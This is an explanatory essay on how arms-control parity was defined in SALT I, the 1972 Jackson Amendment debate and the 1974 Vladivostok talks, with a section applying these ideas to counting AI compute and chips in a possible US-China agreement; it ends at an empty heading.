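# Equal numbers or offsetting advantages: how rival powers have defined parity, from the 1972 Jackson Amendment to AI

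## What parity means and how it can be counted

In arms control, two rival powers have parity when both accept that their strength is equal. Governments have written parity into agreements in two main ways. Under numerical equality, both sides accept the same ceiling on the same counted item. For example, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union 200 defensive interceptors each, later 100, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. Under offsetting asymmetries, each side keeps a lead in something different, and the two governments treat the leads as balancing.

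The choice became a political issue in the United States that same year. A companion agreement on offensive missiles left the Soviet Union with more launchers, and the Senate asked that future treaties not limit the United States to lower levels than the Soviet Union. A negotiation between the United States and China over artificial intelligence (AI) could raise the issue again, since one side might lead in chips and the other in electricity supply. In both cases, the question is whether an agreement needs equal figures to win acceptance at home and to last, or whether governments can defend a trade of unlike advantages to legislators and citizens who cannot easily check it.

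### The weapons and their units

A launcher is the device that fires a missile, such as an underground silo or a tube in a submarine. It was the basic unit of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the US-Soviet negotiations of the 1970s, partly because the two powers wanted to verify their agreements without entering each other's territory (Atomic Archive, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*). Silos suited this because they are large and stay in place. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a common pattern in which states regulate the physical features they can observe, even when their real worry is the payload.

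A warhead is the explosive charge that a missile or bomber delivers. On a missile, it travels inside a reentry vehicle, a shell that protects it as it falls through the atmosphere. A count of launchers gives little idea of the number of warheads, because one missile can carry a MIRV (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle) payload, which holds several warheads that can each strike a different target.

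Throw-weight is the payload a missile can lift toward its target. The 1979 SALT II treaty, reproduced by the American Presidency Project as *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, defines it as the combined weight of the reentry vehicles, the mechanism that aims and releases them, and the aids that help them get past defenses. Throw-weight indicates a force's potential. In March 1973, the Soviet Union had not yet tested a MIRV. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council* from that month records CIA director James Schlesinger telling President Nixon that the Soviets could put about 12,000 warheads on their missiles if they matched American technology, though Schlesinger expected them to choose fewer.

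A long-range bomber, or "heavy bomber" in treaty language, can carry nuclear weapons from its own country to the rival's. SALT II named the existing types (the B-52 and B-1 for the United States, the Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev for the Soviet Union) and included a clause to cover future types that could do the same job. A forward-based system is a US aircraft or missile close enough to Soviet territory to strike it without intercontinental range, such as a fighter-bomber at a base in Europe. Soviet negotiators wanted to count these systems and American negotiators did not, so the two sides disagreed about which weapons to include in the total as well as how large the total should be.

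Every such treaty also needs counting rules, which set how many units an item counts as, regardless of what it actually carries. Under SALT II, once either side had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, including any that carried a single warhead. The rule overstated some forces, but it meant that nobody had to inspect the nose cones.

### An invented example

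Suppose side A has 100 launchers with three warheads on each, and side B has 150 launchers with one warhead on each.

| | Side A | Side B | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 100 | 150 | B, by 50 |
| Warheads per launcher | 3 | 1 | A, by 2 |
| Total warheads | 300 | 150 | A, by 150 |

Using correct arithmetic, a legislator on side A who counts launchers will conclude that A is a third behind, while a general on side B who counts warheads will conclude that B has half as many as it needs.

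An equal ceiling of 100 launchers would require B to dismantle 50 and A none. The gap in warheads would then widen from 300 against 150 to 300 against 100. A ceiling of 150 launchers would require no cuts, but it would let A build 50 more, and at three warheads each A would reach 450 warheads.

An equal ceiling on warheads shifts the burden from B to A. At 150, A would have to remove half of its warheads, either by giving up 50 launchers or by loading fewer warheads on each missile, while B could keep everything it has. At 300, A could keep its whole force and B could double its warheads. B might build 150 more launchers, or it might fit a second warhead to each existing missile if the missiles have enough throw-weight and its engineers have mastered MIRVs. The two governments could also adopt both lower ceilings, 100 launchers and 150 warheads, which would require B to cut launchers and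 A to cut warheads.

The level at which parity is set matters as much as the unit counted. Before the SALT II talks opened in late 1972, US officials considered a common ceiling at the American total of about 2,200 missiles and bombers, the Soviet total of about 2,500, or a much lower figure of about 1,500, according to the Defense Department's *SALT II*, a chapter of its official history. All three would have set equal limits for both sides, but they differed in who would have to cut, who might have to build, and how hard it would be to persuade the Soviet side.

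### Equal ceilings, equal forces, equal results

Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, told the March 1973 meeting that everyone wanted equality from the talks and that the real question was how to define it. He listed four possible definitions, only one of which counts hardware: equality in first-strike capability, in second-strike capability (what a side can do after absorbing an attack), in numbers of launchers and reentry vehicles, and in "assured destruction capability" (the power to inflict unacceptable damage in reply).

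An agreement or a balance can make three separate things equal: the ceiling on forces, the forces each side holds, and the results those forces can achieve.

The ceiling is a legal right to build up to a given number. If A and B both accept a ceiling of 150 launchers but A never builds more than 100, their forces are unequal under equal ceilings. Kissinger made the same distinction between "real" and "theoretical" equivalence. A common ceiling at the Soviet level would have allowed the United States to build up, but Nixon doubted that Congress would pay and called that right theoretical. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council* for October 1974, President Ford also asked what use there was in rights that Congress would not fund. Schlesinger, by then secretary of defense, answered that the agreement would run for 11 years and should not tie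 a future government to the smaller number. Both had a fair point, since an unused right does nothing for the balance of forces next year but is a form of insurance. It also spares a government from having to explain why it accepted a lower number.

Equality of result is harder to see. The Defense Department's historians use this sense when they define strategic parity as each superpower having enough weapons that those left after a devastating first strike could still do unacceptable damage to the attacker. The invented countries can meet that test with their unequal forces. Suppose each keeps half of its launchers on submarines that the other cannot find, and loses everything on land in a surprise attack. A would still have 50 launchers with 150 warheads, and B would have 75 launchers with 75 warheads. If 50 warheads are enough to ruin either country, neither gains by attacking first, and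 the difference between 150 and 75 matters little in deciding whether to attack.

Equal counts can still be dangerous. If both sides have 100 launchers in silos, each with three accurate warheads, an attacker can use one or two warheads to destroy three, so the side that fires first ends up with more warheads. The historians make this criticism of the SALT agreements, which limited launchers while both powers kept adding MIRVs.

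### Totals, trades and legibility

An equal aggregate is a single ceiling on the combined number of several weapon types, the same for both sides. SALT II set one such total for land-based launchers, submarine launchers, heavy bombers and ballistic missiles carried by aircraft, and let each side choose its own mix within further limits on particular types. This suited two powers with very different forces, and it fitted the American doctrine of essential equivalence, which held that forces should be equal overall but not necessarily in every component. An equal aggregate still involves an implicit conversion between weapons, because the parties agree to count a bomber and a silo as one each, although no military planner would treat them as interchangeable.

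Offsetting asymmetries makes the conversion explicit. Elliot Richardson, secretary of defense in early 1973, called the idea "asymmetrical parity", and Kissinger's memoirs, in the extract that ran as Time's *The Detente Dilemma*, refer to "counterbalancing asymmetries". Any such bargain implies an exchange rate, which is the amount of one asset that the parties accept as equal to a given amount of another. If the two invented countries froze their forces and declared them balanced, B's lead of 50 launchers would offset A's lead of 150 warheads, at a rate of one launcher to three warheads. One option put to Ford in October 1974 set a Soviet lead of 200 in total missiles and bombers against an American lead of 300 in MIRVed missiles, a rate of two to three.

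No market sets the rate at which one kind of weapon offsets another, and experts on the same side can disagree about it. Schlesinger argued that once a country had 600 or 700 MIRVed missiles, another 300 had considerably less value, so the rate depends on how many a country already owns. Measuring weapons in a common unit does not settle the rate either. Missile throw-weight and bomber payload are both measured in pounds, and Kissinger observed in 1973 that adding them together made the two superpowers look roughly equivalent. But he thought the sum was misleading, because missile payload was suited to a first strike and bomber payload to retaliation.

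Exchange rates can also become outdated. If B learns to put three warheads on each of its missiles, it will have 450 warheads to A's 300 and will lead on both counts, without breaching a bargain that limited only launchers. Richardson had a similar worry about asymmetrical parity, that the United States and the Soviet Union would each keep its own advantages, with no route to a more equal outcome later. A ceiling on both leads would close the loophole in the example, but it would add a second thing to verify. Equal launcher ceilings keep the published figure equal, but they have the same weakness because either party can add warheads beneath them.

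That figure matters because of numerical legibility. Terms are numerically legible if a non-expert can compare them as figures, without converting between unlike things. "The same number of launchers each" meets this test, but with "Two hundred more launchers for them and 300 more MIRVed missiles for us", the listener has to know what a MIRV is worth before deciding who did better. Schlesinger called equality in the totals "visually very important" and predicted that an ordinary member of Congress would see any other treaty as unequal. Ford disagreed, and thought the public could follow an argument about weapons on targets more easily than one about "holes and numbers of bombers".

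Research on arms control gives some support to legibility. Lamberth and Scharre find that countries at war have complied better with simple rules, above all complete bans, than with conditional ones. They add a large exception. The United States and the Soviet Union managed to live with complicated limits, partly because only two parties had to agree and the limits applied to building weapons in peacetime.

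### Units for AI

Compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems, is the nearest thing AI has to a launcher count. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes two meanings of the word, the total number of operations that go into a task and the capacity of the hardware in operations per second. A limit on total operations would restrict what a country does with its machines, while a limit on hardware capacity would restrict which machines it has.

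The usual measure of total operations is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence training computation* (2026) defines one FLOP as a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. The total also depends on counting rules. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, counts a combined multiply-and-add as two FLOP and does not adjust for the precision of the numbers, although an operation at higher precision may be worth more.

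For hardware, analysts often use the H100-equivalent, which expresses the performance of any AI chip as a multiple of one Nvidia H100 processor. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, across chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates that estimate to January 2026. Although an equal ceiling in this unit would look as clear as an equal number of launchers, it would depend on a table of exchange rates between different companies' chips, which somebody would have to draw up and revise as new chips appeared. The parties would also have to decide whose compute to count, since the amount a developer uses differs from the amount it owns. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* makes this distinction explicit.

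Algorithmic efficiency is how much AI capability a given amount of compute yields. Two countries with equal stocks of chips may end up with unequal AI if one has more efficient algorithms. Researchers agree that efficiency has been rising fast, but they do not know precisely how fast. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* cites a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold, and attributes much of the gain to better data.

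A negotiator who wanted to trade chips against algorithms would therefore have a fairly good count of the chips but a very wide estimate for the algorithms. Inspection would not necessarily narrow that estimate. Chips are physical objects that a government can track, but as Lamberth and Scharre point out, a state could simply update its software after the inspectors left.

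## SALT I and the Jackson Amendment, 1972

On May 26, 1972, President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty set equal limits for both countries, while the Interim Agreement on strategic offensive arms set unequal ones. Senators spent much of that summer arguing over whether the United States had accepted a weaker position than the Soviet Union.

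### The terms of the Interim Agreement

The Interim Agreement mostly froze what already existed. Its text, reproduced in the National Academies' *SALT I Interim Agreement*, barred both sides from starting to build fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs, long-range land-based missiles) after July 1, 1972. Both could finish launchers already under construction and modernize their missiles. Neither could convert a launcher for a light or pre-1964 missile to hold a modern heavy one, but the delegations never agreed on a definition of "heavy", so the American side had to announce its own.

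The text contains no figure for land-based launchers. Officials and senators used totals of 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet launchers, which counted those in place or under construction. Soviet negotiators would not state their number, as Senator Stuart Symington of Missouri pointed out during the debate, so the 1,618 was a US intelligence figure. A protocol did set exact ceilings for submarines.

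| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers, existing or under construction | 656 | 740 |
| Total usually quoted | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Ceiling on submarine launchers | 710 | 950 |
| Ceiling on modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

By the usual totals, the Soviet Union was ahead by 648 launchers, or 38 percent. Adding the higher submarine ceilings to the land-based figures would count some launchers twice, because each side could exceed its starting number of submarine launchers only by retiring an equal number of older launchers. If the United States replaced 54 old land-based launchers with 54 new submarine tubes, it would have 1,000 land-based launchers and 710 submarine tubes, still a total of 1,710. A Baltimore Sun editorial, reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972) for August 11, gave a different Soviet total of 2,130.

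The agreement left out bombers, forward-based systems and the number of warheads on each missile. It would expire after five years unless a fuller agreement replaced it, and its terms were not to prejudice later limits. The Department of State (1972) called it "limited in scope and time" when submitting it to Nixon.

### Why Nixon and Kissinger accepted the gap

From 1969 to 1972, the Soviet Union added land-based launchers quickly while the American number barely changed. William Van Cleave, a political scientist who had advised the American SALT delegation, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in July 1972 that each side had about 1,040 when the talks began in November 1969 (*Military Implications of the Treaty on the Limitations of Antiballistic Missile Systems*, 1972). By May 1971 the Soviet Union reportedly had about 1,450, and a year later more than 1,600.

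Kissinger defended the agreement by comparing it with what would happen without one. In a White House briefing on June 15, which Senator John Cooper of Kentucky read into the Congressional Record (1972) for September 14, Kissinger said that the agreement perpetuated nothing that did not already exist, and that the useful question was where the United States would be by 1977 without a freeze. The administration projected that, without one, the Soviet Union would add 1,000 land-based missiles over five years and have a fleet of more than 90 modern missile submarines.

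Van Cleave distrusted that projection. Officials had predicted for years that Soviet construction would soon level off, and they began to forecast rapid growth only when they had an agreement to defend. The forecast also assumed that the United States would do nothing in response, although Nixon had spoken of spending another $15 billion a year if the talks failed. Van Cleave preferred to compare the agreement with the balance of 1969, or with an American proposal of August 1970 that, according to press reports, would have set equal levels. By that measure the United States had lost a great deal of ground. But he also told the senators that Moscow had shown no interest in equal levels at any point in the talks, which implies that Moscow was not offering an equal freeze in 1972.

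Kissinger's other defense was that American advantages outside the agreement made up for the Soviet lead within it. MIRVs gave the United States a two-to-one lead in warheads, which he expected to last through the agreement's five years even if the Soviets developed MIRVs. The United States also had more bombers, more effective bombers, and forward-based systems. Geography helped its submarines too. By one estimate, the Soviet Union needed three submarines for every two American ones to keep the same number on station. He said the two sides had roughly the same number of launchers once bombers were included.

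This was a case for offsetting asymmetries, but the two governments had never agreed on which advantages offset which. In a formal statement on May 17, the Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, explained the submarine figures differently, citing the missile submarines of America's NATO allies and American submarine bases overseas. He said the agreement only partly compensated the Soviet Union for its disadvantage. The American negotiator, Gerard Smith, rejected that reasoning a week later. When Semenov repeated the statement on the day of the signing, Smith rejected it again. The agreement listed the unequal numbers without stating what offset them, so Washington could tell senators that warheads and bombers balanced the Soviet lead, while Moscow held that part of the lead was compensation for the allied submarines and overseas bases, and that it was owed more.

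### The amendment and its rivals

Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State, supported large defense budgets and was deeply skeptical of détente, the policy of easing tensions with Moscow. Because the Interim Agreement was an executive agreement rather than a treaty, Nixon sent it to both houses of Congress for approval by joint resolution, which Jackson could amend.

In Jackson's amendment, Congress "urges and requests the President to seek a future treaty" that would not limit the United States to "levels of intercontinental strategic forces inferior to" those allowed to the Soviet Union. This wording set a minimum only for the United States, so a treaty that allowed it more forces than the Soviet Union would have satisfied the amendment. The amendment also cited the ABM Treaty as its model of equality and called for a vigorous program of weapons research and modernization. Jackson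 wanted the treaty to set equal numbers, and he wanted the United States to keep working on technology, which no treaty limited.

The clause was advisory and did not change the Interim Agreement. Senator Jacob Javits of New York still thought it mattered, because it would commit each senator who voted for it to a policy for years ahead. The Senate would also have power over the next agreement if it were a treaty, because 34 senators in a full chamber could deny it the required two-thirds majority.

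The White House endorsed the amendment but not Jackson's statement that it excluded American nuclear forces in Europe from the calculation of equality. Nixon's press secretary, Ronald Ziegler, said on August 9 that this matter should be left to negotiations. According to the Sun editorial, the administration accepted equal numbers only after Jackson dropped a harsher proposal, which threatened to end the agreement if the Soviets pursued a huge buildup. Meanwhile, a Pentagon spokesman said the department was recommending superiority in technology because the agreements ruled out superiority in missile numbers.

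Not all of Jackson's allies read the text his way either. John Stennis, a cosponsor and the chairman of the Armed Services Committee, said on August 15 that a permanent treaty must balance launchers, warheads, destructive power and room for growth, which was close to the position of Jackson's opponents.

J. William Fulbright, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, offered a substitute that called for negotiations on the basis of "overall equality, parity, and sufficiency", taking account of all relevant factors of quality and quantity. "Sufficiency" was Nixon's term for having enough force to deter an attack. Jackson objected that the three words did not mean the same thing and that none had a clear definition. He also said that "overall" would bring aircraft carriers and American planes in Europe into the count, and that the reference to quality would commit the Senate to limits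 nobody could verify, such as limits on the accuracy of Soviet missiles. The substitute lost, 48 to 38.

Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force, then proposed to strike out the word "intercontinental" so that forward-based aircraft would count. He said he would vote for Jackson's amendment with that change, and that no meaningful second agreement was possible without it. He asked why Moscow would sign a treaty that ignored planes able to reach its cities from bases close to its borders. Senator Frank Church of Idaho compared Jackson's method to a gold scale on which the United States put only some of its weapons. Equality measured this way, Church argued, would leave the United States ahead.

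The Senate kept the word when it adopted the amendment, with some changes to the text, by 56 votes to 35. The vote took place on September 14, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824*, and the Congressional Record shows that the clerk read the amendment to the Senate that day. Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, incorrectly dates the vote to September 11 in Arms Control Wonk's *The Jackson Amendment* (2009). The House accepted the Senate's version by 308 to 4 on September 25, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 594*. The resolution became Public Law 92-448 on September 30, according to *Congressional Joint Resolution on the Interim Agreement* (1973).

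### Jackson's standards, applied to the forces of 1972

Jackson described equality in several ways during the debate. Krepon's collection of Jackson's floor statements begins on August 3, when Jackson asked what was wrong with having the same number of land-based and sea-based missiles. On August 11 and again on August 14, he called for equal numbers of launchers, taking throw-weight into account. By September 7 he listed the forces to be balanced as land-based missiles, submarine missiles and intercontinental bombers. On the day of the vote he asked for equal numbers of intercontinental forces, with an allowance for size or throw-weight.

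Under the standard of August 3, the Soviet Union led by 564 land-based launchers and 84 submarine launchers, or 648 in all. Moscow would have had to make almost all the changes needed to reach equality. Jackson told the Senate that equal levels would require the Soviets to stop at 44 modern submarines and dismantle some land-based missiles, many of which he called obsolete.

Allowing for throw-weight makes the Soviet lead larger, because American missiles generally lifted far less, according to the Defense Department's historians. How much larger depends on how many American missiles count as equal to one Soviet missile, which Jackson did not specify in these statements. If, hypothetically, an average Soviet missile could lift as much as two American ones, the 2,358 Soviet launchers would equal 4,716 American ones, and the Soviet Union would have to cut its force to 855 launchers to match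 the 1,710 American ones. A different ratio would lead to different limits, and either treaty could be described as "taking account of throw-weight".

Counting bombers as well as missiles narrows the Soviet lead. That autumn's combined totals were about 2,200 American and 2,500 Soviet. Subtracting the missiles leaves roughly 490 American bombers and 140 Soviet ones. With bombers included, the Soviet lead falls from 648 to about 300, or 14 percent. Kissinger called the totals "roughly the same", which understated the gap, but 14 percent was much easier to defend than the 38 percent gap in missiles alone.

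The combined standard, Jackson's final formula, is the hardest to apply because it could yield a large Soviet lead or almost none, depending on which payloads it counts. Senator Edmund Muskie of Maine understood Jackson to mean missile throw-weight only, which would widen the Soviet lead again. If the allowance also covered bomber payloads, the two forces would be roughly equal by the figures Kissinger presented to Nixon the following March.

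Counting warheads instead of missiles and bombers puts the United States ahead. Senator Hubert Humphrey of Minnesota put the American total at 5,700 on submarines, bombers and land-based missiles. Kissinger's two-to-one ratio would imply about 2,850 Soviet warheads, which is plausible for a country with some 2,500 missiles and bombers and no MIRVs.

| What counts | United States | Soviet Union | Result |
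|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers | 1,710 | 2,358 | Soviet lead of 648 |
| Missile launchers, adjusted for throw-weight | Lighter missiles | Heavier missiles | Larger Soviet lead |
| Missile launchers and long-range bombers | About 2,200 | About 2,500 | Soviet lead of about 300 |
| Warheads | About 5,700 | About 2,850 | American lead of about two to one |

Counting forward-based systems would have widened the American lead, but senators disagreed about how much. Symington pointed to 14 first-line aircraft carriers and to nuclear-armed planes at bases around the world. Jackson replied that most American warheads abroad were mines, artillery shells and air-defense weapons. He said that perhaps a few tens of planes could survive a Soviet attack and still reach Soviet targets.

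The United States was behind the Soviet Union on every launcher count Jackson used. It was clearly ahead only in warheads, and Jackson refused to accept that lead as compensation for having fewer launchers. He had a reason to treat warheads differently.

### Whether a technical lead fades

Jackson argued that if the United States accepted extra Soviet launchers in exchange for extra American warheads, it would be relying on "an ephemeral advantage" and the Soviets on permanent ones. A treaty fixes the number of launchers for as long as it lasts, but the Interim Agreement did nothing to stop the Soviet Union from developing MIRVs and catching up in warheads. Jackson added that the Soviets had always been able to match American technology when they chose to.

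The arithmetic supports him. If both sides eventually put three warheads on every missile, 1,710 American launchers would carry 5,130 warheads and 2,358 Soviet launchers would carry 7,074. The United States would lose its lead in warheads to the Soviet Union, which already led in launchers. Soviet missiles also had room for more than three warheads each. Schlesinger's figure of 12,000 potential Soviet warheads rests on the same logic.

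Jackson applied the argument to bases too. He said the United States had recently had bases in France, Libya and Okinawa, and that those in Iceland were now under threat. Any advantage that depends on a third country's permission can disappear without the rival doing anything.

In October 1972, a CIA representative told a meeting of American officials that the existence of a big new Soviet missile had been confirmed. It was to replace the SS-9, then the only Soviet missile able to threaten American silos. The Defense Department's historians write that by 1974, new Soviet missiles that combined large throw-weight, better accuracy and MIRVs were becoming a real threat to the Minuteman, the main American land-based missile.

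Jackson's timing was less certain. Symington cited an administration projection of 10,000 American warheads against 4,000 Soviet ones in 1977, when the Interim Agreement would expire. On that forecast, the American lead would grow during the agreement's life. Kissinger saw this as an advantage of the deal, which stopped the Soviets from competing in numbers, where they did best, and confined the race to technology, where the United States had been ahead. A country that keeps renewing its lead does not lose it on a fixed schedule, and the research program in Jackson's own amendment was based on that assumption. His argument worked best against a long treaty. He accepted that limit, saying that terms tolerable in an interim agreement would be intolerable in a permanent one.

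Equal launcher numbers would not have solved the problem Jackson described, either. Suppose a treaty had brought the Soviet Union down to 1,710 launchers, the same number as the United States, but each Soviet missile was heavier and carried five warheads to the American three. The Soviets would have 8,550 warheads to the Americans' 5,130, a wider gap than unequal launchers produced in the earlier example. This is why Jackson kept returning to throw-weight. But allowing for throw-weight again requires converting between unlike things, which reintroduces the vagueness he criticized in Fulbright's substitute.

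Jackson's opponents had a more basic objection, that launcher counts were a poor measure of what the forces could do. Muskie listed what the counts left out, including accuracy, reliability, the ability to survive an attack and the quality of command systems. Humphrey told the Senate that two American missile submarines could destroy more than 100 of the largest Soviet cities, and that the United States had more than 40 such submarines. If that was enough to deter an attack, a Soviet lead of 648 launchers did not change the decision facing either government. Privately, National Security Council analysts argued that American submarines would keep the balance stable even if the Soviets could destroy every Minuteman in its silo, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought such a strike would be extremely difficult, if not impossible.

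This reply is strong on deterrence, but it does not answer two of the points in favor of counting launchers. One is that launchers are easier to verify. Jackson noted that the United States could not tell how many warheads a Soviet missile carried, whereas satellites could photograph silos and submarines. Governments can still consider warhead numbers when they decide what launcher ceilings to accept, but they cannot easily hold each other to a warhead limit that neither can check.

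Politically, Van Cleave argued, living with a Soviet lead was different from having Congress formally consent to one. He thought consent would look like approval, and other countries might adjust their foreign policies to it. He cited Defense Secretary Melvin Laird's testimony in February 1972, before the agreement, that a substantial Soviet lead in missile submarines could have a tremendous effect on American foreign policy. The agreement then allowed the Soviets 62 submarines and the United States 44. This does not show that any government changed its policy because of the published figures, but it helps explain why so many senators cared about a gap that military officials were willing to accept.

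Soviet leaders also cared about equality. Church recalled that the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, repeatedly raised the principle when they met in July 1971. Soviet leaders wanted the count to include the forward-based systems, so Symington expected the amendment to wreck the next round of talks. His forecast was too pessimistic, since the Soviet Union agreed to equal totals at Vladivostok in 1974.

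### Jackson as judge of the next treaty

In Krepon's reading, Jackson knew that he could not stop the SALT I agreements, so he wrote an amendment whose demand few senators would want to oppose in public. It would strengthen the American position in the next talks and give him grounds to criticize whatever came out of them. Krepon writes in Arms Control Wonk that Jackson, as the amendment's author, "positioned himself to become the arbiter" of how well later governments met its standard.

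The debate gives this reading a good deal of support. If Jackson had defined equality by one number, he would have found it hard to reject a treaty that delivered it. Because he could choose among launchers, throw-weight and bombers, a treaty could pass one test and fail another. Jackson judged that SALT II, which President Carter signed in 1979, fell short even though it set equal ceilings. The shifting definitions do not prove that he planned it this way. By September 14, 1972, he had combined them into a single formula, and a sincere critic worried about both numbers and missile size could have reached the same one.

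Jackson's influence extended beyond the amendment. Senior officials regarded him as the key figure in winning Senate approval for the next treaty, according to the Defense Department's history. Although Jackson would later judge that treaty as a senator, Nixon gave him the unusual privilege of choosing the Joint Chiefs of Staff's representative on the SALT delegation, and he picked Lieutenant General Edward Rowny of the Army.

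Before new talks opened in Geneva on November 21, 1972, ten weeks after the Senate vote, American officials had decided to start by proposing equal total numbers of missiles and bombers. This matched the standard Jackson had stated on September 7 and departed from the unequal numbers the administration had just defended to the Senate. Jackson may not deserve all the credit for the change, since the United States had reportedly proposed equal levels two years earlier.

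## Vladivostok, 1974: equal totals instead of a trade of launchers for warheads

American negotiators in Geneva proposed equal totals for almost two years without progress, while Nixon and Kissinger offered Moscow unequal ones in top-level talks. When Gerald Ford became president in August 1974, his advisers still disagreed about which kind of equality to seek. In November, Ford and Brezhnev met near the Pacific port of Vladivostok and agreed that each country could have 2,400 delivery vehicles (missile launchers plus heavy bombers), including no more than 1,320 missiles with MIRVs. They chose equal numbers even though Ford and Kissinger both told Brezhnev during the talks that an unequal deal made sense on its merits.

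### Two failed trades and a longer agreement

In March 1974, Brezhnev proposed extending the Interim Agreement for three years, with limits of 1,100 MIRVed missiles for the United States and 1,000 for the Soviet Union. At a summit that June, Nixon proposed a two-year extension with limits of 1,100 and 700. Both proposals kept the Soviet lead in launchers and compensated the United States with a lead in MIRVed missiles, which was 100 in Brezhnev's proposal and 400 in Nixon's. Moscow rejected Nixon's proposal. Kissinger told Ford that Brezhnev's constrained almost nothing on the Soviet side, according to the State Department's minutes of a National Security Council (NSC) meeting on September 14.

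Nixon made that offer 21 months after Congress adopted the Jackson Amendment. The amendment concerned a future treaty, so a short extension of an interim agreement did not directly conflict with it. But the amendment alone did not stop him from proposing unequal launcher numbers.

The Americans then switched to proposing a ten-year agreement, and the Soviets accepted this in principle. Kissinger reasoned that a five-year limit would either cut into weapons that both sides were already building or allow them all, whereas over ten years each side could slow its buildup. The longer term also suited two new American weapons, the B-1 bomber and the Trident submarine missile, which would not have their full effect until 1980 or later. But it brought the agreement closer to the kind of lasting treaty in which Jackson had demanded equality.

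Kissinger still hoped for a trade. Over breakfast at the Pentagon on August 30, he asked Schlesinger whether the delegation could offer the Soviets a lead in total launchers in return for an American lead in MIRVed ones. Schlesinger replied that MIRVs were "a lot of crap", according to the Defense Department's history. The warheads on Poseidon, the newest American submarine missile, were too small and inaccurate to destroy Soviet silos, so he saw little point in giving up launchers for more of them.

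### The choices before Ford

Kissinger described the main approaches to Ford at an NSC meeting on October 7, according to the State Department's minutes. The simplest was to allow each side the same total of missiles and bombers, say 2,000, with no limit on MIRVs. Kissinger disliked it. He expected the Soviets to spend months working out why Washington had dropped its demand for MIRV limits, and to conclude that it planned to put MIRVs on everything. If the common total were 2,500, he said, he would have "a hard time defending it intellectually, to myself".

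A stricter version also limited each side to 6 million pounds of missile throw-weight. American missiles could lift about 4.5 million pounds, so the United States would have had to change almost nothing. The Soviet Union would have had to dismantle all its heavy missiles, remove about 200 submarine missiles and deploy only about 400 of a possible 1,030 new medium-sized ones. Kissinger doubted that Moscow would redesign its force to meet the limit.

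The third approach, "balanced advantages", was the trade Kissinger had raised at breakfast. The Soviets would have 2,200 missiles and bombers to the Americans' 2,000, and the Americans would have 1,350 MIRVed missiles to the Soviets' 1,050. Fred Ikle, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had a variation he called "equal rights unequally exercised". Each side could choose more missiles or more MIRVs, but not both. This combined the two ideas of parity, since the rule would be identical for both countries but their forces would still differ. Kissinger suspected that the Soviet system could not handle an open choice and that Washington would have to say which option it wanted each side to take.

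Schlesinger wanted equal totals above all, with limits on MIRVs or throw-weight if he could get them. He said unequal totals would have little support in Congress and "would violate the Jackson Amendment", although the amendment was only advisory. He advised that if Ford preferred an unequal treaty, it would be easier to sell after the 1976 election. General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also wanted equal totals, along with a downward trend in the numbers.

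Brown weakened the case for a trade by admitting that the United States already had more MIRV capacity than it needed. Kissinger answered that if 300 extra MIRVed missiles were little help to the United States, 200 extra Soviet launchers could do it little harm. Schlesinger disagreed because each launcher is also a separate target that an attacker must hit, and because other people would notice the difference. Ford leaned toward Kissinger and offered to defend the trade in a debate.

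In *Meeting of the National Security Council*, written for the next NSC meeting, Kissinger (1974) described equal numerical limits as an effort to achieve "nominal parity". The phrase fits his view that the two sides would be equal mainly in the published figures.

### The offers before the summit

Kissinger flew to Moscow later that month. Brezhnev offered a ten-year agreement with 2,400 launchers for the Soviet Union and 2,200 for the United States, and justified the difference as compensation for British and French submarine missiles. According to the Defense Department's history, Kissinger saw no military problem with the difference. He told Ford that the United States planned to have only 1,976 launchers, that reaching even 2,200 would be expensive and unnecessary, and that the Soviets could not turn an extra 200 into a meaningful advantage. He still recommended pressing for equality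 because of "the adverse political reaction you might suffer".

Brezhnev would accept an agreement that gave the United States the right to 2,400 launchers in 1985, but only if Washington promised not to exercise that right. Kissinger sought a compromise, and on November 13 he gave the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, a counterproposal that allowed unequal forces through 1983 and equal forces in 1984 and 1985. Through 1983, the Soviets would have 200 more launchers in total, and the Americans would have up to 200 more MIRVed missiles. This offset launchers against MIRVed missiles at a rate of one to one, whereas the October option had valued two launchers at three MIRVed missiles.

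| Proposal in 1974 | Total, US / USSR | MIRVed missiles, US / USSR |
|---|---|---|
| Brezhnev, March | Interim Agreement levels | 1,100 / 1,000 |
| Nixon, June | Interim Agreement levels | 1,100 / 700 |
| NSC option, October: equal totals | 2,000 / 2,000 | No limit |
| NSC option, October: balanced advantages | 2,000 / 2,200 | 1,350 / 1,050 |
| Brezhnev, October | 2,200 / 2,400 | — |
| United States, November: through 1983 | 2,200 / 2,400 | Up to 1,320 / 1,120 |
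| United States, November: 1984 and 1985 | 2,400 / 2,400 | 1,320 / 1,320 |
| Vladivostok: whole term | 2,400 / 2,400 | 1,320 / 1,320 |

### The evening of November 23

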